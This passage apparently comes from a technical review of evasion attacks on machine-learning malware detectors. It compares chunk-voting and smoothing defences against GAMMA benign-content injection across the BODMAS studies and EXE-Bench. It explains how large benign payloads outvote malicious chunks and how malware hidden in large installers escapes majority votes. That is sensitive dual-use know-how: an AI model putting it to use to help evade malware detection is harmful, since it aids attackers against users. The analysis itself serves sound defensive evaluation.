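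Attacks with the same name also differ in strength between studies. GAMMA evaded MalConv with 24% of files in the study by Saha and colleagues. In the later BODMAS study by Gibert and colleagues, it reduced MalConv's accuracy from 94.2% to 26.2%, so at least 72% of the files MalConv had detected now evaded it. Saha and colleagues gave the attacker only the detector's label, while Gibert and colleagues gave it the score. The two studies also used different sources of benign content and different training files.

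Even the two studies by Gibert and colleagues are hard to compare. Undefended MalConv detected 42.2% of files under GAMMA in one and 26.2% in the other. In the study of RCA and SCA, the attacked file could grow to at most twice its original length. According to the later study, the added content could be twice as long as the original file, but the printed formula for each section's limit divides the number of sections by the file's length. This gives less than one byte, so the actual limit is unclear.

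Such limits matter because the largest payloads, whose chunks can outvote the original ones, are the most dangerous to chunk voting. Gibert and colleagues excluded these payloads from their study of RCA and SCA because they wanted to avoid excessively large payloads, but a malware author has no obvious reason to do so.

The BODMAS attack sample also contains only malware, so results on it cannot distinguish a detector that recognises attacked files from one that is simply more likely to label any file malicious. A fairer comparison would first adjust every detector to the same false-alarm rate. Small differences in accuracy mean little even then, because with 500 files the margin of error on an accuracy of 85.2% is about plus or minus three percentage points.

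### Smoothed detectors in EXE-Bench

*EXE-Bench*, the benchmark by Ponte and colleagues, reports much less favourable results. It attacked 5,000 unpacked malicious programs by overwriting the DOS header, injecting 4,096 bytes after the headers, and using GAMMA to add up to 50 benign sections. The table gives each detector's robustness score, where 1 is the best possible. NGramConv is a small network that looks for short byte sequences in the first 512,000 bytes.

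| Network | Plain | Fixed-size chunks | 12 equal parts | Random chunks | Ordered chunks | Deletion | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| BBDNN | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| AvastConv | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| NGramConv | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.04 |

Every kind of smoothing made MalConv and BBDNN less robust. Chunk voting helped AvastConv and NGramConv, but their scores remained low. No smoothed detector came close to the feature-based model, which scored 0.80.

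These results are not independent of the BODMAS studies, because Gibert is one of the benchmark's two lead authors. However, they come from a common training set and are unfavourable to methods that Gibert helped develop, so bias towards chunk voting is unlikely to explain them.

The apparent conflict comes largely from the size of the payloads. *EXE-Bench* set GAMMA's length penalty to zero so that the attack would inject as much as possible, and some payloads reached several megabytes. The score is the area under the curve of detection rate against payload size, so every byte of payload counts equally. If the largest payload were 5 MB, payloads of up to 10,000 bytes would account for only 0.2% of the area, and a detector could catch all of them and still score close to zero. The BODMAS attacks used shorter payloads, against which chunk voting works well.

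Ponte and colleagues attribute the poor results to the benign content that GAMMA injects, which can outvote the original chunks. Plain BBDNN may score high partly because its input is short.

The comparison has flaws that could favour either kind of detector. Attacking the smoothed detectors directly was impractical, so the researchers tested them on files made to evade other models. This should make the smoothed detectors look better, though less so for attacks that use benign content, which does not need to be tailored to a particular network. On the other hand, the plain networks used thresholds that gave 1% false alarms, while the smoothed ones used a simple majority vote. The printed formula for the detection rate also divides the number of detected files within a given payload size by the number of all attacked files, which would make the rate rise with payload size. The actual calculation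 presumably differs, but the exact scores are somewhat uncertain as a result.

### Attacks on a complete product

All these tests attack one detector at a time, but commercial products usually combine several. In their study of compound detectors, Ponte and colleagues argue that testing a component alone can make a product look weaker or stronger than it is. An earlier component may catch a file that would have evaded the network, or an attacker may concentrate on the few files that evade every component.

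When the researchers used GAMMA to copy sections from benign programs in Chocolatey, a repository of Windows software, the copied content sometimes matched a malware signature. A payload that made the file look more benign to a machine-learning model could therefore cause the signature check to flag it. The researchers also built a version of GAMMA that avoids such matches, so an attacker who knows the signatures can avoid this problem.

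These attacks targeted a feature-based static model. A similar test of a product that uses chunk voting would need to measure how often the signature check or dynamic analysis catches the large benign payloads that can outvote the original file.

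## Where chunk voting fails

Chunk voting limits how many existing votes a payload can change, but a long payload also adds votes. If enough of the added chunks are classified as benign, they outvote the original program's chunks, even if that program is clearly malicious. Gibert and colleagues call this a key vulnerability of their method.

### Payloads as large as the file

Suppose that a share a of the original chunks vote malware, and a share b of the payload's chunks vote benign. The two sides tie when the length of the payload, as a multiple of the original file, is

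r = (2a − 1) / (2b − 1)

If 95% of the original chunks vote malware and 95% of the payload chunks vote benign, the vote ties when the payload is as long as the original file (r = 1). If only 60% of the original chunks vote malware, it ties at r = 0.22. A base classifier that recognises benign content less reliably takes a longer payload to outvote. If 95% of the original chunks vote malware but only 70% of the payload chunks vote benign, the tie comes at r = 2.25, but such a classifier would also raise many false alarms.

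Gibert and colleagues tested their detectors against increasing lengths of injected benign code. Detection fell significantly once the injected code was as long as the original file. Certified accuracy for insertions reaches zero at the same length, so the effect of ordinary benign code is close to the worst case in the proof. The attacker doesn't need to know the network's weights or search for effective bytes.

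Gibert and colleagues reply that their defence at least forces attackers to inject substantial payloads, whereas a few hundred bytes can evade undefended detectors and those that use random copies. But adding bytes is little burden to an attacker. None of the study's test files exceeded 1 MB, so doubling one adds at most a second to a download at 10 megabits per second. The larger file would not stand out, since Windows programs over 2 MB are common. Many attacks begin with a small program that downloads the rest, and doubling a 20,000-byte program adds only 20,000 bytes.

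A larger file can be a disadvantage to an attacker. Email services limit attachments, usually to tens of megabytes, and more copied content gives a signature check more to match. But a very large file may also escape analysis. *Delphi Scanner* (Brahimi, Cohadon and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector that classifies programs by the Windows functions they import and rejects files over 100 MB to save memory. Larger files also require more computation from the defender, because a file twice as long has twice as many fixed-size chunks to classify. Chunk voting therefore makes evasion harder mainly for attackers who can't lengthen the file and have to overwrite existing bytes.

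### Programs with a small malicious part

Users need to know whether any part of a file is harmful, so majority voting fails when an attacker hides malicious code in a legitimate installer. If a 50 MB installer contains 200 KB of malicious code, about 99.6% of its chunks are harmless. The vote would label the installer benign even if the base classifier judged every chunk correctly.

Undefended MalConv has an advantage here, because benign content elsewhere in the file doesn't weaken its response to the malicious part. When Hrdonka and Jureček placed malware behind a complete benign program, their undefended network still caught almost all of it. A majority vote would probably have missed much of it, at least where the benign program was longer than the malware.

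This weakness follows from the certificate. Suppose a detector labels a clean installer benign and certifies that verdict against any patch of up to 10% of the file. If an attacker overwrites less than 10% of the installer with malicious code, the detector will still label it benign. The same guarantee prevents attackers from disguising malware with a small benign payload.

Training labels cause a second problem. Gibert and colleagues acknowledge that most of the code in a file labelled malicious may be benign. For a type of chunk that occurs in both classes, training error is lowest when the chunk's score equals the share of its occurrences that come from malicious files. If a library routine appears in 30% of malicious files and 20% of benign ones, and the classes are the same size, that score is 0.6. The harmless routine then adds a full vote for malware to every program that contains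 it.

Training may also miss the malicious code entirely. If malicious code takes up 1% of a large file and training draws one small chunk from the file in each of 50 passes, the chance that no chunk includes any of it is about 60%. In that case, every chunk drawn from the file teaches the network to associate ordinary code with malware. Gibert and colleagues suggest labelling chunks individually, but someone would first have to find the malicious code in each training file.

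### Other voting rules

A detector could flag a file even when fewer than half of its chunks look malicious. The table shows how this would affect a malicious file with 95% malicious votes and a benign program with 1,000 chunks, assuming that every chunk of added content votes benign.

| Share of malicious votes needed to flag a file | Added benign content the malware verdict withstands (multiple of file size) | Mistaken chunks that cause a false alarm |
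|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.9 | 500 |
| 25% | 2.8 | 250 |
| 10% | 8.5 | 100 |
| 1% | 94 | 10 |

Lower thresholds make it much harder to dilute the malicious votes, but they also let fewer misclassified chunks trigger a false alarm on a benign file. Even a threshold of 1% would miss the installer in the example above, because only 0.4% of its chunks contain malicious code.

The extreme version of chunk voting flags a file if any chunk looks malicious. If the base classifier wrongly flags one benign chunk in 1,000 and its errors are independent, a harmless million-byte program with 1,954 chunks has an 86% chance of a false alarm. Keeping that chance to 1% would require an error rate of about one chunk in 194,000. Errors within a program tend to occur together, so the real false-alarm rate would be lower, but long harmless files would still be flagged more often than short ones.

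Another option is to flag a file when a fixed number of its chunks are classified as malicious, whatever the file's length. Appending benign content could not reduce that count. But if the base classifier wrongly flags 1% of benign chunks, a harmless million-byte program would have about 20 false detections and a harmless 50 MB program almost 1,000. To avoid flagging large harmless files, the required number would have to grow with file size, and appending benign content would then help the attacker again.

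The base classifier could also abstain on chunks that contain little evidence for either class. Gibert and colleagues describe this option for sorting malware into families but did not implement it. Abstaining would stop common library code from deciding the vote. It would also leave fewer votes, so fewer files would have a lead large enough to certify.

Changing the threshold does not have to invalidate the certificate. Ponte and colleagues kept smoothed detectors at a simple majority in *EXE-Bench* because they were concerned that tuning the output might interfere with certification. For chunk voting, the proof needs only a small change. If a file with N chunks counts as malware when at least tN of them vote malware, a patch that touches Δ chunks cannot change a malware verdict as long as

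n_m ≥ tN + Δ

Setting t = 1/2 gives the original condition. A vendor can therefore raise t to reduce false alarms and still certify verdicts, although fewer malicious files will qualify.

### Packed files and very small files

Compression and encryption make bytes look almost random, so the chunks of a packed program look alike. The base classifier is likely to give most of them the same label, which depends on whether such content was more common in malicious or benign training files. A thousand such votes contain little more information than one. The unpacking code and the headers may be more informative about the program, but if they take up 10,000 bytes of a 500,000-byte file, they affect only about 2% of the chunks.

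The vote on a packed file can therefore be nearly unanimous and still wrong. The wrong verdict may still be certified against a large patch, since the certificate guarantees only that such a patch will not change the verdict. Detectors that don't split files into chunks also have trouble with random-looking content, as the false alarms of Eljamal and Hendawi's transformer showed.

The attack tests in *EXE-Bench* do not measure the effect of packing, because Ponte and colleagues used only unpacked programs to avoid breaking them during editing. To test their own detector more directly, Brahimi and colleagues collected 106 malicious programs packed with UPX, a common packing tool, and unpacked each one to get two versions of the same malware. A similar comparison would show how much packing affects chunk voting. Brahimi and colleagues also display the file's entropy, a measure of randomness,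 to warn users that packing may have hidden some evidence. A chunk detector could use the same measure to send packed files for dynamic analysis.

Very small files have too few votes for errors to cancel out. If the base classifier is right about 70% of chunks and its errors are independent, a majority of three chunks is right only 78% of the time. Ties count as malware, so a benign file with two chunks passes only if both votes are correct, which gives it a 51% chance of a false alarm. Smaller chunks give such files more votes but do not help against large payloads. Adding just 10,000 bytes to a 10,000-byte program makes the payload half of the file, whatever the chunk size.

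### False alarms

Test sets for malware detectors are often about half malware, but most files that people download or open are harmless. If 100 out of 100,000 files are malicious, a detector with a 96% detection rate and a 4% false-alarm rate flags 96 malicious files and 3,996 benign ones. Only about 2% of the flagged files are malicious.

These rates are realistic for a research detector. Brahimi and colleagues caught 94.7% of malware and wrongly flagged 758 of 19,037 benign files, or 4.0%. They report a false-alarm rate of 2.0% because they divide by all the test files, including the malicious ones. On their balanced test set, 96% of flagged files were malicious. If only one file in 1,000 were malicious, that share would again be about 2%.

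Gibert and colleagues do not report false-alarm rates for chunk voting, but their results allow an estimate. Their AUC is almost equal to accuracy for every detector, which suggests that they calculated it from the final verdicts. In that case, the AUC is the average of the detection rate and the share of benign files that pass. The table uses the AUC and the detection rate on their sample of 500 malicious files to estimate the false-alarm rate.

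| Detector | Detection rate | Estimated false-alarm rate | Malicious share of flagged files at 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv, undefended | 94.2% | 0.4% | 20% |
| MalConv, 512-byte chunks | 96.8% | 4.7% | 2% |
| MalConvGCT, undefended | 95.0% | 1.7% | 5% |
| MalConvGCT, 2,048-byte chunks | 97.0% | 4.4% | 2% |
| AvastConv, undefended | 97.8% | 0.4% | 18% |
| AvastConv, 1,024-byte chunks | 94.2% | 2.1% | 4% |

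The sample has only 500 files, so each estimated rate could be off by one or two percentage points. The increase in false alarms is clear for MalConv but less certain for the other two networks. If the MalConv estimate is right, chunk voting raised that network's false alarm rate roughly tenfold, which would explain part of the higher detection rate on both clean and attacked malware.

Deployed detectors need far lower false-alarm rates. If a detector catches 96% of malware and one file in 1,000 is malicious, a false-alarm rate of 1% means that about 9% of flagged files are malicious. At a rate of 0.1%, the share is 49%. For nine out of ten alarms to be correct, the rate has to be about 0.01%, or one benign file in 10,000.

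Ponte and colleagues set their whole compound-detector pipeline to a false-alarm rate of about 1%, and one of the fastest versions still detected about 96% of malware. They also discarded every signature that caused even one false alarm on the training data, and used a list of known harmless files to prevent other false alarms. In *EXE-Bench*, the feature-based model had almost perfect detection at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. The chunk-voting studies report results only for a simple majority, so it is unclear how much malware these detectors would catch at such low rates. Small files would limit any tuning of the voting threshold, because in a file with three chunks the share judged malicious can take only four values.

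### Ageing

Malware and ordinary software both change, so a detector loses accuracy after training. Gibert and colleagues tested on newer files than they trained on, but their dataset, BODMAS, covers only August 2019 to September 2020. Their accuracy figures are therefore weak evidence of performance several years later.

The gap is longer in *EXE-Bench*, where some test files are more than four years newer than any training file. Chunk voting made little difference to MalConv on the newer files, but NGramConv did worse with every kind of chunk voting. Its F1 score was 0.70 as a plain network, 0.63 with fixed-size chunks and 0.54 with each of the other three placements.

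The best six models' scores rose and fell from one four-month period to the next instead of falling steadily, possibly because some periods had few files. Ponte and colleagues weight each period by its number of files, and 43% of the files date from early 2022, so that period has the largest influence on the overall score. They dated programs by the timestamps inside them, which malware authors can fake, and could remove only clearly implausible dates.

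Frequent retraining is the usual remedy, and chunk voting makes it faster. MalConv took 19.5 hours to train as a plain network, 2.1 hours with fixed-size chunks and about an hour with random or ordered chunks. Masking took 146 hours. The feature-based model took about seven hours the first time, nearly all of it spent extracting features. Once the features existed, training took four minutes, so a vendor can update this model with new files faster than any of the networks.

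### Ranking on practical measures

*EXE-Bench* averages four scores: accuracy on the test set, accuracy on newer files, robustness and speed. The table gives this average for each network and type of smoothing. The feature-based model scored 0.86.

| Network | Plain | Fixed-size chunks | 12 equal parts | Random chunks | Ordered chunks | Deletion | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
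| BBDNN | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| AvastConv | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| NGramConv | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.19 |

Chunk voting clearly improved only AvastConv, whose plain version had trained badly. Chunk voting always ranked above deletion and masking overall, largely because it is faster. When Ponte and colleagues left speed out of the ranking, BBDNN with deletion rose from 22nd place to fourth.

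Speed makes up a quarter of the score, which favours chunk detectors, but users might give it less weight. The feature-based model takes about 0.14 seconds per file, compared with about 0.01 for MalConv with fixed-size chunks. Few people would notice the difference when opening a single program, but a vendor scanning millions of files would. Ponte and colleagues suggest that fast models could serve as a first filter before slower analysis.

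### Chunk voting as one stage of a product

The compound-detector study's design shows how chunk voting could fit into a larger product, although the study did not test a smoothed model. The static stage clears files with very low malware scores, blocks those with very high scores and sends the rest for dynamic analysis. In the most aggressive setting, the lower threshold was about 3.7%.

If the share of malicious votes replaced that score, the large-payload attack would become much harder. An attacker whose file starts with 95% malicious votes must add benign content almost as long as the file to win a simple majority. Bringing the malicious share below 3.7% would take about 25 times the file's length. A smaller payload could still prevent an immediate malware verdict, but the file would then go to dynamic analysis.

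Many ordinary files would go there too. The certified accuracy of MalConv with 512-byte chunks implies that only about 40% of BODMAS test files had at least 95% of their votes on the correct side. With thresholds of 3.7% and 96.3%, chunk voting would therefore settle well under half of these files correctly. In the compound study, the feature-based model settled about 80% of its test files by itself. The study's emulator, which imitates Windows, took about eight seconds to run each file. A vendor could loosen the vote-share thresholds, but smaller benign payloads would then be enough to clear a file.

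Dynamic analysis is also a weak backup. Ponte and colleagues found that detection fell when the static stage passed more files to their dynamic model, because the dynamic model was less accurate. When trained on the fewest files, it stopped almost none of the attacks that had evaded the first two stages. It contributed to the defence only when trained on the full dataset.

Signatures complement chunk voting because a single match anywhere in a file is enough and benign content cannot outvote it, so they could catch known malicious code inside a large installer. In the standard version of the pipeline, signatures stopped about 75% of attacks when the attacker did not know them and about 25% when the attacker did. New malicious code in the same installer would match no signature, and with only 0.4% of the chunks affected, the chunk vote would probably clear the file without dynamic analysis.
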